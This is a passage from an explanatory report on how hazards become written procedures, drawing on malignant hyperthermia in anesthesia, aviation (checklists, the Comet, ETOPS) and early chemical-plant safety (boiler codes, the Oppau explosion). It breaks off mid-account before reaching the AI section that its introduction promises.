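# How new hazards become matters of procedure in aviation, chemical processing, anesthesia and AI

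## What makes a hazard fit for a written procedure

A hazard is a source of possible harm. When an industry meets a new one, its experts usually have to improvise. Over the following years or decades, the industry learns to control some of these hazards with written rules. This is called codification, and it turns what practitioners have learned into a checklist, a technical standard or a law. Commercial aviation, chemical processing and anesthesia have all done this, at different speeds and with different kinds of rules. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now write safety rules too, partly for harms that have not happened yet, and people disagree about whether anyone knows enough to write them. The answer depends on what a written procedure needs in order to work.

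Within living memory, treatment of malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to certain anesthetics, went from improvisation to a step-by-step procedure. In 1960 a 21-year-old student arrived at the Royal Melbourne Hospital with a broken leg. Two medical reviews, *Ryanodine receptor 1-related disorders* and *Real Evidence and Misconceptions about Malignant Hyperthermia in Children*, describe the case. The student worried more about the anesthetic than about his leg, because ten of his relatives had died during or after general anesthesia. They had received ether or ethyl chloride, so the anesthesiologists chose halothane, then a new drug. The choice was reasonable, but halothane triggers the same reaction. After ten minutes his pulse was racing, his blood pressure was falling and he was growing hot. According to MHAUS's *Dr. Michael Denborough*, an obituary of the physician who later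 investigated the family, the staff stopped the halothane and packed the student in ice, and he recovered.

Other patients died. Gibson and Gardiner (1969), in *Malignant Hypertonic Hyperpyrexia*, described a team that massaged a patient's heart, injected calcium into it and shocked it back into a normal rhythm, then lost the rhythm again and could not restore it. Britt and Kalow (1970), in *Malignant Hyperthermia*, gathered the records of 89 patients, of whom 57, or 64 percent, had died. Doctors had given 19 patients whose muscles were already rigid more succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that is itself one of the condition's triggers, and all 19 grew stiffer.

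Researchers know that malignant hyperthermia occurs when certain drugs make the muscle cells of susceptible people release calcium far too fast, so that the muscles burn energy without pause and the body heats up. *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025* (Tsutsumi, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026), written for the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, lists its warning signs as an unexplained rise in exhaled carbon dioxide above 55 millimeters of mercury, an unexplained fast pulse, rigid muscles, and a temperature that climbs half a degree Celsius within 15 minutes. Anyone who suspects the reaction should stop the triggering drugs, declare an emergency, ventilate the patient with pure oxygen at twice the normal rate or more, and give dantrolene without waiting for a firm diagnosis. The first dose is at least 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, preferably 2, over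 about ten minutes. The team then reassesses the patient every ten minutes and repeats the dose as needed until the signs recede.

Tsutsumi and colleagues estimated the death rate from malignant hyperthermia at 70 to 80 percent in the 1960s and between zero and 18 percent in 2010. The written procedure and the drug dantrolene cannot account for all of that fall. Gong (2021), in *Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available*, collected 92 published cases from China, where most hospitals could not get the drug. Among patients who never received it, deaths fell from 33 of 59 before 2011 to 9 of 25 afterwards. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with earlier recognition and better general care also saving some people.

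In 1960, malignant hyperthermia was a novel hazard because nobody yet knew its causes or warning signs well enough to say in advance what to do. It has since come close to being a proceduralizable hazard, one that people can recognize in advance and reliably control by following a written rule. It doesn't seem to fully meet that definition, since Tsutsumi and colleagues base many of their recommendations on expert opinion and case reports, and expect doctors to depart from them when the patient requires it.

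### Recognition and the three modes of work

Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) why recognition matters so much. He divided human performance into three modes. People do skill-based work automatically, as when riding a bicycle. In rule-based work, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, someone else's instructions or earlier problem-solving. In knowledge-based work, no stored rule fits, so the person has to state the goal, reason from an understanding of how the system works, and test a plan mentally or by trial and error.

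An operator can use the same instrument in all three ways. In Rasmussen's illustration, an operator who keeps the needle of a flowmeter at a set point is working by skill. If the valve is shut and the needle still shows a flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the needle has not moved after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to reason about the pipes, which may be leaking.

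People find that last shift hard to make. Rasmussen quoted congressional testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much coolant because he was interpreting it through the emergency procedure, which the plant's designers had based on the accidents they anticipated. Another recalled the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

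A written procedure supports rule-based work, so it helps only when someone can recognize the situation it was written for. Chris Johnson, summarizing Rasmussen's scheme, says that people doing such work typically err by misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule, or misremembering the right one. A checklist on the wall prevents errors of memory but does much less to prevent misclassification, because someone who has misread the situation will reach for the wrong checklist. The extra succinylcholine given in the 1960s was probably a result of misclassification. A doctor who had never heard of malignant hyperthermia would take a patient's stiffness as a sign that more muscle relaxant was needed.

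### Goal, process and action rules

Rules also differ in how much they leave open. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, restates with examples a classification that Hale and Swuste published in 1998. A goal rule fixes the result. For example, a factory may release no more than 200 tons of mercury into the atmosphere each year. A process rule fixes how to reach a decision. A firm must assess the risks before starting any new task, for instance, or must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An action rule fixes the exact act or physical state, such as requiring everyone on the construction site to wear an approved hard hat.

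Rule-makers can often write rules for the same hazard in more than one of these forms. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets limits on radiation dose and lets each licensee decide how to stay under them. The NRC says a prescriptive version might have set time limits for particular radiation areas and rigid rules on respirators and protective suits. For malignant hyperthermia, European guidelines specify 36 vials of dantrolene within immediate reach and another 24 within an hour, while Tsutsumi and colleagues specify no quantity and leave each hospital to judge its own preparedness.

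Anyone can check whether an action rule is being followed. An inspector can see that a machine guard is in place without waiting for an accident. Action rules also suit emergencies, when nobody has time to deliberate, and activities in which people must predict one another's actions, such as driving on one side of the road. However, Hale and colleagues argue that each action rule covers few cases, so a regulator needs a great many, and that these rules accumulate exceptions, including some in which following the rule is dangerous. A firm with a thick rulebook may also become less willing to pay for experts who could handle unusual cases. Goal and process rules meet fewer exceptions, but somebody still has to turn them into specific actions, and small firms often lack the time and competence to do so. In practice, choosing between these types of rule means deciding who works out the specific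 actions and how far from the hazard they are when they do it.

These claims are mostly postulates drawn from earlier work, and Hale and colleagues found few studies that compare styles of regulation. One study they cite, of electric utilities, linked flexible, outcome-based environmental rules to higher productivity and inflexible action rules to lower productivity. This is evidence about cost and doesn't show which style prevents more accidents.

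### A working test

Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) noted that little had been written about how to decide which safety rules are needed. The five conditions below are a working test of whether a hazard is ready for a written procedure, assembled for this report from work on rules and human performance. They are not a published scale, and nobody has validated them against accident records.

1. People can recognize the situation in advance.
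2. They know the cause.
3. The prescribed act works across the cases that the rule covers.
4. Results come back soon enough to correct the rule.
5. The system stays similar between the writing of the rule and its use.

Recognizing a hazard depends on equipment as much as on the hazard itself, so a better instrument can make one recognizable even if no one's theory of the disease has changed. In Britt and Kalow's records, all six patients whose temperature stayed below 103 degrees Fahrenheit survived, but roughly one in six survived once it had passed 107. If a doctor noticed the fever late, it was usually too late to save the patient. After its first case, the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto began to measure temperature continuously during anesthesia, and it later identified several more cases. Carbon dioxide monitors have since added another warning. In Gong's Chinese cases, a rise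 in exhaled carbon dioxide was the most common first sign, ahead of fever.

People seem to need less than a full mechanism to write a procedure. In those six mild cases, the doctors had stopped the anesthetic within three or four minutes of starting it, which pointed to a usable rule (stop at once) while the biology was still obscure. The evidence was thin, since some of the six might have had a mild reaction anyway. Even now, Tsutsumi and colleagues describe the exact action of dantrolene as unclear. But people do need to know enough about the cause to decide what the rule should cover. The Melbourne team knew that ether was dangerous to this family but not which other drugs shared the danger, so they avoided ether and used halothane, which was also dangerous.

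Exceptions arise under the condition about the prescribed act. Dantrolene acts directly on the calcium release, and repeating the dose until the signs recede lets one procedure cover both mild and severe reactions. But calcium channel blockers, which doctors use for some irregular heartbeats, may stop the heart of a patient who has also had dantrolene, so the guideline has to include a warning against an otherwise ordinary treatment.

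Clinicians at the bedside get feedback within ten minutes, but the people who write the rule get it very slowly, because the reaction occurs in somewhere between 0.18 and 3.9 of every 100,000 general anesthetics. Japan has recorded little more than 600 cases since the 1960s, and the society relied on international literature when it recommended a larger first dose than in its 2016 version. *Working to rule, or working safely* (Hale and Borys, 2013) puts the monitoring and adaptation of rules at the center of managing them. That monitoring has little evidence to draw on when a hazard is rare or its harm appears years later.

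A hazard's stability is easy to overlook in anesthesia because the human body changes so slowly, but the machines change faster. Before operating on a patient susceptible to traces of old anesthetic, staff flush the machine with clean gas to remove them. Newer models tend to need longer flushing, typically 60 to 100 minutes. A hospital that kept its old machine's flushing time for a new one could follow its own rule exactly and still expose the patient.

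A hazard can meet each of the five conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Malignant hyperthermia meets some of them well but meets the feedback condition only passably. When a hazard's cause is poorly understood, or nobody knows an action that works against it, a goal rule or a process rule may still be suitable, because both let the people on the spot decide what to do. An action rule would be premature codification, because its makers would be fixing it before they knew enough to aim it at the right cause or judge whether it worked. Goal and process rules are looser, but they can also be premature. A goal rule is of little use if nobody can measure the result, and a process rule for risk assessments achieves little if nobody can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

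### Risk levels and the barriers between them

The test concerns single hazards, but Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (2005), asked what separates dangerous fields of work from very safe ones. They measured safety by the rate of catastrophes per exposure, such as one anesthetic or one flight.

| Approximate risk of catastrophe per exposure | Fields at that level |
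|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Pioneering work without limits on performance, including the most audacious surgery |
| 1 in 10,000 | Surgery overall; many small chemical companies and charter airlines |
| 1 in 100,000 | Larger chemical companies in France |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Anesthesia in otherwise healthy patients, though researchers dispute the rate |
| Better than 1 in 1,000,000 | Civil aviation, nuclear power and railways in Europe |

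Amalberti and colleagues place five barriers along this scale. To leave the most dangerous level, a field has to accept limits on its maximum performance, as an airline does when it cancels a flight for bad weather. Second, its professionals have to give up some of their autonomy, as airline captains did when training in crew teamwork reduced their authority. The third barrier is the passage from craftsman to "equivalent actor". Passengers do not ask who is flying the plane, while most surgical patients can name their surgeon. The fourth is the need for someone at the top to arbitrate between safety measures, because people under legal pressure start to adopt measures that mainly protect themselves. In France, after contaminated blood had infected patients with HIV, new controls made transfusion much safer, but donations became scarce, many physicians cut back on blood, and severe anemia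 returned. The last barrier is the need to simplify the rules. European aviation regulators were adding more than 200 policies, guidance documents and rules a year and discarding none, while the accident rate stayed flat.

The numbers are rough because fields count exposure in different units, and Amalberti and colleagues say they reason more from relative ranking than from precise values. The table also compares different fields at one time, which matters more for the history of any one industry. Reading it as the stages of a single industry's life, from pioneers at 1 in 100 to airlines at one in a million, is therefore an inference. Amalberti and colleagues lean toward this reading. They write that most industries have left a pioneering phase behind, and that aviation worked on the first three barriers in the 1980s and 1990s. But they do not give accident rates for any industry as it crossed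 each barrier. Himalayan climbing, one of their examples, has not progressed this way. Climbers who attain more than three of the 8,000-meter peaks have faced a risk of death above 1 in 30 for more than fifty years.

History gives some support to the idea of stages. *Not flying by the book* (Bohn, 2013), a draft study of military aviation, traces how flying moved from a craft to standard procedures, and attributes many deaths in the Second World War to air forces that made the change slowly. Whether other fields can make the same change depends partly on the work, because heavy standardization requires stable conditions, which non-emergency anesthesia has and emergency surgery lacks. Stable work is easier to write rules for and may be safer to begin with, which complicates any claim that rules made the safest fields safe. Amalberti and colleagues expect some kinds of work never to reach the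 safest level, so they sort fields into two tiers. They put commercial aviation and routine anesthesia in the tier where rule-based behavior dominates, and chemical production, intensive care and the military in the tier where people frequently have to fall back on knowledge-based work.

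## How aviation turned investigated crashes into rules

Commercial aviation is now among the safest fields in Amalberti's table, but it started near the dangerous end. The US Post Office began flying mail in 1918, in planes with open cockpits and no lights. Pilots strapped maps to their legs and followed directions such as "fly a little west of south for about seven minutes" (USPS, 2016). Roughly 230 men flew the mail before private carriers took over in 1927, and by Smithsonian Magazine's count 32 of them, about one in seven, died in crashes. According to a Post Office statement preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, 19 people died in 1.3 million miles of flying in the service's third year, or one for every 69,000 miles.

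The service learned from these deaths informally, modifying its planes by trial and error. Over the following decades, the industry developed a more systematic way to turn crashes into rules. Investigators work out what happened and classify the cause using shared terms. Regulators then write and enforce a rule, and later accident data give some idea of whether it worked.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US Department of Commerce the job of regulating flight. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of twin-engine airliners, says the government hoped to win public confidence by setting safety standards. One early aim was to have airfields close enough together that a plane in trouble could glide to one. The department licensed pilots and aircraft, so it could withhold a license from anyone who ignored its rules.

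It also counted accidents, as did the Army and the Navy, but each used its own definitions, so nobody could combine the records. In 1928 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, brought the three together to agree on a common scheme, which it published as *Aircraft Accidents* (1928). Investigators were to record the type of accident, the injuries, the damage, and the immediate and underlying causes, and to divide responsibility by percentage. In the committee's worked example, a seaplane's engine stops at 200 feet. The pilot starts to land in the open sea, changes his mind, stalls while turning toward a bay and spins into the ground. The committee attributed 25 percent of the accident to the ignition system, where a gear tooth had cracked, 35 percent to the pilot's judgment and 40 percent to his technique.

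Those percentages were less exact than they look. Holloway and Johnson, in *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, write that modern investigators have mostly stopped using them, because there may be no objective way to weigh a human error against an engineering fault. The committee called its own division between human and mechanical causes more or less arbitrary, since somebody designed, built or inspected every part that fails.

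Sorting the same accidents in more than one way was more useful. When the committee sorted them by cause, it attributed more than half to pilots, and found it hard to see what to do about that. When it sorted them by type and result, tail spins were by far the most common kind of fatal accident. This suggested building airplanes that resist spinning and training pilots to avoid and recover from spins. In 1931 the agency flew ten ordinary airplanes through two situations that people thought led to many crashes, a stall during a forced landing and an engine failure just after takeoff (*The Behavior of conventional airplanes*, 1931).

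By then the Commerce Department was publishing accident figures every six months. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) reports 67 accidents in 24.7 million miles of scheduled flying in the first half of 1932. Passengers died in six of them, or about one such accident per 4 million miles. The air mail figure counts deaths of any kind, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

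### Flying in cloud

Fog, snow and ice killed several of the mail pilots. Air Mail Pioneers' list of deaths includes one pilot who flew into a mountain in fog in 1925 and another who hit trees during a forced landing in a snowstorm. Whether a pilot flew in such weather depended on his nerve and his superiors' orders. According to HistoryNet, Otto Praeger, the postal official in charge, ordered two reluctant pilots to take off from a foggy field at Belmont, New York. They tried but came back, and he fired them both. On July 22, 1919, after two weeks with 15 crashes and two deaths, a third pilot refused to leave the same field. The pilots and the postal officials seem to have had no agreed visibility limit to settle such disputes.

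Pilots did not at first understand why clouds were so dangerous even to people who flew well. Without a visible horizon, a pilot judges what is level partly from the balance organs of the inner ear, which stop registering a turn once it becomes steady. A pilot in a long, gentle bank therefore feels level. On straightening out, the pilot feels the plane tipping the other way and "corrects" it back into the turn, which can tighten into a spiral. In the 1920s William Ocker, a US Army pilot, demonstrated the illusion on the ground with a rotating chair. Blindfolded pilots could not reliably tell which way they were turning or whether they had stopped. More experience of flying by feel did not prevent the illusion, so pilots had to learn to ignore the feeling and rely on their instruments.

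Pilots also needed reliable instruments. In September 1929 James Doolittle, another Army pilot, took off, flew a short course and landed, all with a hood over his cockpit, while a second pilot sat ready to take over. He relied on an artificial horizon, a gyroscopic direction indicator, a sensitive altimeter and a radio beam. During the 1930s US regulators began to require airline pilots to prove that they could fly this way, and created the instrument rating, a qualification that a pilot must hold before planning a flight through cloud.

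Regulators also set numerical weather limits. According to DeSantis, when Boeing was designing its 727 airliner around 1960, a twin-engine airliner needed a cloud base of at least 300 feet and a mile of visibility to take off, while one with four engines needed 100 feet and half a mile. These are action rules, in the terms used earlier. They apply regardless of the pilot's skill, but they would have settled the argument at Belmont, because a manager in a hurry cannot easily dispute a measured cloud base.

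Pilots need an instrument rating to fly in cloud, but private pilots without one still die after straying into it, usually because they expected the weather to stay clear. The rule works best for airlines, which have dispatchers, forecasts and someone to check that it is followed.

### The Model 299 and the checklist

On October 30, 1935, the crew of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio with the rudder and elevator locked. The plane climbed far too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, crashed and burned. Ployer Hill, an experienced Army test pilot on his first flight in the type, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, died of their injuries.

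Such locks stop the wind from banging the control surfaces about while a plane is parked. The co-pilot, Donald Putt, recalled that on earlier aircraft they were pieces of wood with red streamers attached (Samuel, *30 Oct 1935*). The Model 299 instead had pins inside the structure, which the crew released from the cockpit, so there was no longer a visible reminder to unlock the controls. Putt said that neither he nor Hill had released the pins.

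According to the Army's investigating board, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the elevator had locked in a slightly raised position. This made little difference on the runway, so nobody noticed it there. In the air, the force on the elevator grew with the square of the speed and pushed the nose up. When the pilot pushed the control column forward, he moved only the small trim tabs on the elevator's edge, which made matters worse. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would have discovered the problem in time.

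Schamel writes in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* that the investigation found "pilot error", but the board did not use that phrase. The board said the crew might have pressed the release handle only partway, or that the mechanism might have failed after they pressed it fully. Putt's account suggests that the crew most likely just forgot to press it.

The Army gave its main order to Douglas but bought 13 more of the Boeings for testing. Twelve went to a bomber group in Virginia, whose crews knew that another accident would end the program. Schamel writes that the pilots drew up four checklists, to use at takeoff, in flight, before landing and after landing, so the pilot and co-pilot could confirm each necessary step. The twelve planes then flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. It is impossible to say how much the checklists contributed, because the crews also trained rigorously,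 planned carefully and had their commanders watching them.

Written reminders were older than this. Walter Boyne's *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) traces them to Army regulations of 1911, which required the pilot and the mechanic to inspect the plane separately before each flight. Notes from a British squadron in 1918 had Bristol Fighter pilots check that the pressure was holding, the ignition was fully advanced and the temperature was between 65 and 85 degrees. Pilots had to learn such lists by heart, and the Royal Air Force still expected this in 1937, but the American crews read their list in the cockpit when they needed it.

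The checklist suited this kind of memory failure. Releasing the locks is simple, and an experienced pilot does such things by routine, which Rasmussen would call skill-based work. Routine depends on cues, and Hill had probably built his routine on aircraft whose locks he could see. A checklist supplies the missing cue on every flight, whoever is flying, but it works only if crews use it properly, and Boyne notes that accident reports are full of crews who did not.

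### The Comet and metal fatigue

One crash was enough to produce the checklist because the cause was plain and the remedy cost almost nothing. The crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, were harder to explain. The Comet entered service in May 1952, and in January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline withdrew its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They could not find it, so they modified the aircraft to guard against every cause they could think of, including engine fires. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. The modifications had been reasonable guesses, but none dealt with the real fault.

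Investigators at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, with each cycle simulating a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the evidence apart. The cabin tore at the corner of an opening, long before the end of its expected life. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads crack metal that could easily bear the same load once.

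De Havilland had also run fatigue tests, and its test section had lasted several times longer. But engineers had earlier put that section under unusually high pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to cracking. So the company had tested for the right hazard but got a falsely reassuring result. Fatigue tests on complete airframes and structures that can survive a crack in one part until somebody finds it both became normal for later airliners.

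### Learning from accidents that did not happen

Crash investigations come only after the harm is done, and NACA's committee had seen an alternative in 1928. Its scheme included a class for mechanical failures that caused no accident, such as an engine failure followed by a safe landing. The committee admitted that this class did not strictly belong in an accident analysis, but thought the same methods could be used to study "potential accidents".

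Human errors are harder to find out about than mechanical failures because people have reasons not to report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing everyone aboard, after its crew misunderstood what an air traffic clearance allowed and descended too early. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

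The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a program for reporting near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents.

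These reports are good at revealing hazards nobody had thought to look for, but they don't reliably show how common a hazard is. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, and a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to file them.

### How far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport

Regulators can count engine shutdowns accurately, and from 1985 they used the count to loosen an old rule. DeSantis writes that in the early 1950s an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours. In 1953, US regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed the plane could fly with one engine out. The number of engines was a rough stand-in for reliability, but anyone could check it.

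Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines and proved much more dependable. In 1958 regulators required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 they allowed 8,000 hours between overhauls. In 1964 they exempted three-engine jets from the rule that kept planes within 60 minutes of an airport, but they kept the rule for twins. When Boeing pressed them to relax it in the early 1980s, the head of the FAA, Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water. He mainly worried about whether one engine could run the plane's other systems, including hydraulics, electrical power and deicing. Boeing added another generator and better fire suppression in the cargo hold, and Helms reportedly softened. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, called the change premature and argued that no economic gain could balance the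 possible consequences.

On February 1, 1985, a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris, never more than 75 minutes from an airport. Eleven FAA staff aboard watched the engine readings. That June the FAA published the conditions for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. The system is known as ETOPS, now short for extended operations.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how approval worked. The manufacturer first had to show that the airplane's systems could support a long diversion. The combination of airplane and engine then normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, so that engineers could examine the cause of every shutdown and list the corrections. Each airline had to qualify separately. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other figures, which multiplies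 the shutdown rate by the length of the diversion and assumes that the two engines fail independently.

| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with that airplane and engine | Chance of losing the second engine during the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, piston engines in the early 1950s | About 0.25 in practice, with no set limit | None specified | 1 in 4,000 |
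| 120 minutes | About 0.05 | 12 months | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | 1 in 17,000 |

The permitted time tripled while the chance of losing the second engine fell by about three quarters. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the limit on engine shutdowns is even stricter, at one per 100,000 engine-hours, according to MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*.

The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 lost both engines because staff had converted units incorrectly and loaded about half the fuel it needed. The captain, who had flown gliders, landed it on a former air base. Boeing's Dick Taylor replied, correctly, that running out of fuel stops any number of engines, but a twin-engine plane has less margin for other shared faults. In the first months of extended flights, crews had to shut down engines in three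 cases because maintenance mistakes had caused oil shortages. A mechanic who makes such a mistake on one engine may well repeat it on the other, so the rules limit doing the same work on both at once.

After approval, the FAA monitors the shutdown rate, averaged over 12 months and across all aircraft of the type. If the rate rises too far, the FAA can order corrections or withdraw the approval. It treats the figures for individual airlines more cautiously. An airline flying ten twins for ten hours a day each would exceed a limit of 0.01 after a single shutdown, which could easily be bad luck. The FAA therefore asks the airline to investigate and does not revoke its permission on the number alone.

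Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve. The FAA gives much of the credit to ETOPS, since manufacturers had to keep correcting faults to stay under the limit. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group. Engines on larger aircraft improved too. The FAA also attributes this to ETOPS, but it could equally mean that all engines were improving anyway. DeSantis found no extended flight up to 2013 lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. In 2003, a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

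The 777 was approved without the usual service record. Instead, Boeing had to show that it was free of the design flaws found in earlier airplanes and put it through extensive ground and flight tests. This was possible only because manufacturers already had long records of what went wrong with jets.

In 2007 the FAA extended many of the requirements to passenger planes with three or four engines on the most remote routes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) says that the number of engines now matters less to safety than factors that affect every airplane far from an airport. A fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure can force any airplane to divert, and 33 of the 73 losses of pressure at cruising altitude in Boeing's records were on planes with more than two engines.

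### The long-run record, and what the rules contributed

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured passengers' risk of dying each time they board a flight, counting accidents and deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
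| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold in half a century. Accident counts show a similar decline. DeSantis cites one fatal accident for every 150,000 flights in the first two years of widespread jet travel, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 is 60 percent below that of the previous decade.

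Boeing and Airbus both leave the June 2025 Air India 787 crash, which killed 260 people after takeoff, out of their 2025 statistics because investigators have not yet settled the cause. IATA has complained that slow investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Until investigators report, regulators have no established cause to address with a rule.

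Better machines account for part of the improvement. Piston airliners typically cruised at about 16,000 feet, in the weather, while jets flew above most of it and so avoided some of the danger that had led regulators to write rules on flying in cloud. Radar and better navigation also left crews and controllers with less to work out from memory and radio calls.

Fourth-generation jets also have fewer fatal accidents per flight than the generation before them. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the ten-year average at roughly 0.12 to 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for third-generation jets, which introduced electronic cockpit displays and computerized flight management, and at 0.04 for the fourth generation. Computers in the newer jets stop the pilot from exceeding the limits of safe flight, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this protection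 with helping to cut fatal accidents from loss of control by 91 percent.

Airbus pioneered that technology in airliners, so it has an interest in the comparison. The gap looks smaller in Boeing's figures, which count fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft over each type's whole service life. The rate is 3.04 per million departures for a group of types no longer in service, including the Comet and the 707. It is 0.07 for the original Airbus A320 family and 0.08 for the Boeing 737-600 to 737-900, which belong to the third generation and lack the same protection. However, the A320's record includes several earlier years, when flying was more dangerous. Newer types are not always safer either. The 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in its first years of service, has a rate of 0.27.

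The effects of rules and equipment are also hard to separate because regulators often require the equipment. Barnett attributes the improvement to collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and accident investigators, without trying to divide it among them. US regulators made airlines install devices that warn of rising ground, and later collision-avoidance systems. Without those rules, some airlines might not have paid for the equipment.

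Comparing countries gives some idea of how much safety depends on things other than the aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022 a passenger's risk of dying was 36.5 times as high in the third tier as in the first, although manufacturers sell much the same airliners around the world. Older planes, poorer airports and harder terrain explain some of that gap, and sorting countries by safety record exaggerates it. Even so, the gap is much larger than the roughly threefold difference between Airbus's third and fourth generations of aircraft. Training, maintenance and the enforcement of rules probably explain a good part of the gap.

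## How chemical processing learned to study a plant before it runs

Airlines around the world fly a small number of aircraft types, so a fault that investigators find after one crash often exists on hundreds of other planes, and one rule can address them all. Chemical plants vary much more. Two plants that make the same product may differ in their reactions, the size of their vessels or their cooling methods, so what engineers learn from an accident at one may not apply at the other. Waiting for accidents is also a terrible way to learn when a single accident can kill hundreds of people, including neighbors who had no say in the risk. In the 1960s, a chemical company began to search for hazards in a plant's drawings before the plant was built. Other companies adopted the method, and governments later legally required such studies at many plants.

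### Boilers and exact rules

Boiler explosions were one hazard in these factories that did suit exact rules. They happened often in the nineteenth century, usually because the steam pressed harder than the shell could bear, and engineers could calculate that limit. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress pulling the wall apart equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. If a boiler has a radius of 30 inches and a half-inch wall, steam at 150 pounds per square inch puts a stress of 9,000 pounds per square inch on the steel. Anyone who knows the strength of the steel and its joints can work out whether that is safe.

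The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first boiler code in 1914–15. The code set requirements for materials, wall thickness, joints and the safety valves that let steam out before the pressure gets too high. States could adopt it as law, and an inspector could check a boiler against it without knowing what the factory made. The code worked because boilers fail in much the same way, and because there were enough of them for engineers to learn quickly which designs were weak. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better steel and welding also helped.

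### The explosion at Oppau

A few years after the boiler code, an exact rule at the German company BASF failed disastrously, although it was based on tests and long experience. BASF made nitrogen fertilizer at Oppau, on the Rhine, from equal parts of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulfate, which cannot. The fertilizer set as hard as rock in storage, so workers bored holes in it and broke it up with explosives.

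BASF had tested the mixture first. *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016) describes how BASF's chemists put 10-gram samples into a hole in a lead block, set off a detonator inside and measured how much the hole grew. Pure ammonium nitrate enlarged the hole by about 150 cubic centimeters, a mixture with 60 percent nitrate by 35 to 39, and the factory's 50 percent mixture by only 3. BASF concluded that the fertilizer had little or no explosive power below about 60 percent nitrate, and kept it at 50 percent to leave a margin.

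Experience seemed to confirm this. The factory's managers estimated that workers had fired 20,000 to 30,000 shots without harm. The workers usually set off two to five cartridges at a time, but had once set off 150 together.

In the winter of 1920–21, BASF changed the way it dried the fertilizer. Until then, workers had blown air over the hot slurry as screws moved it along metal channels. In the new process, compressed air sprayed the slurry through a nozzle, and it dried as it fell. The resulting powder was drier and easier for farmers to spread. From late May 1921, workers kept the nozzle in one position inside a silo, above openings that led to a conveyor belt. Some of the spray missed the openings and built up into a wall about 2.5 meters high, while fine dust settled all over the silo. The summer was exceptionally hot and dry, and the powder's water content fell from about 4 percent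 to about 2 percent.

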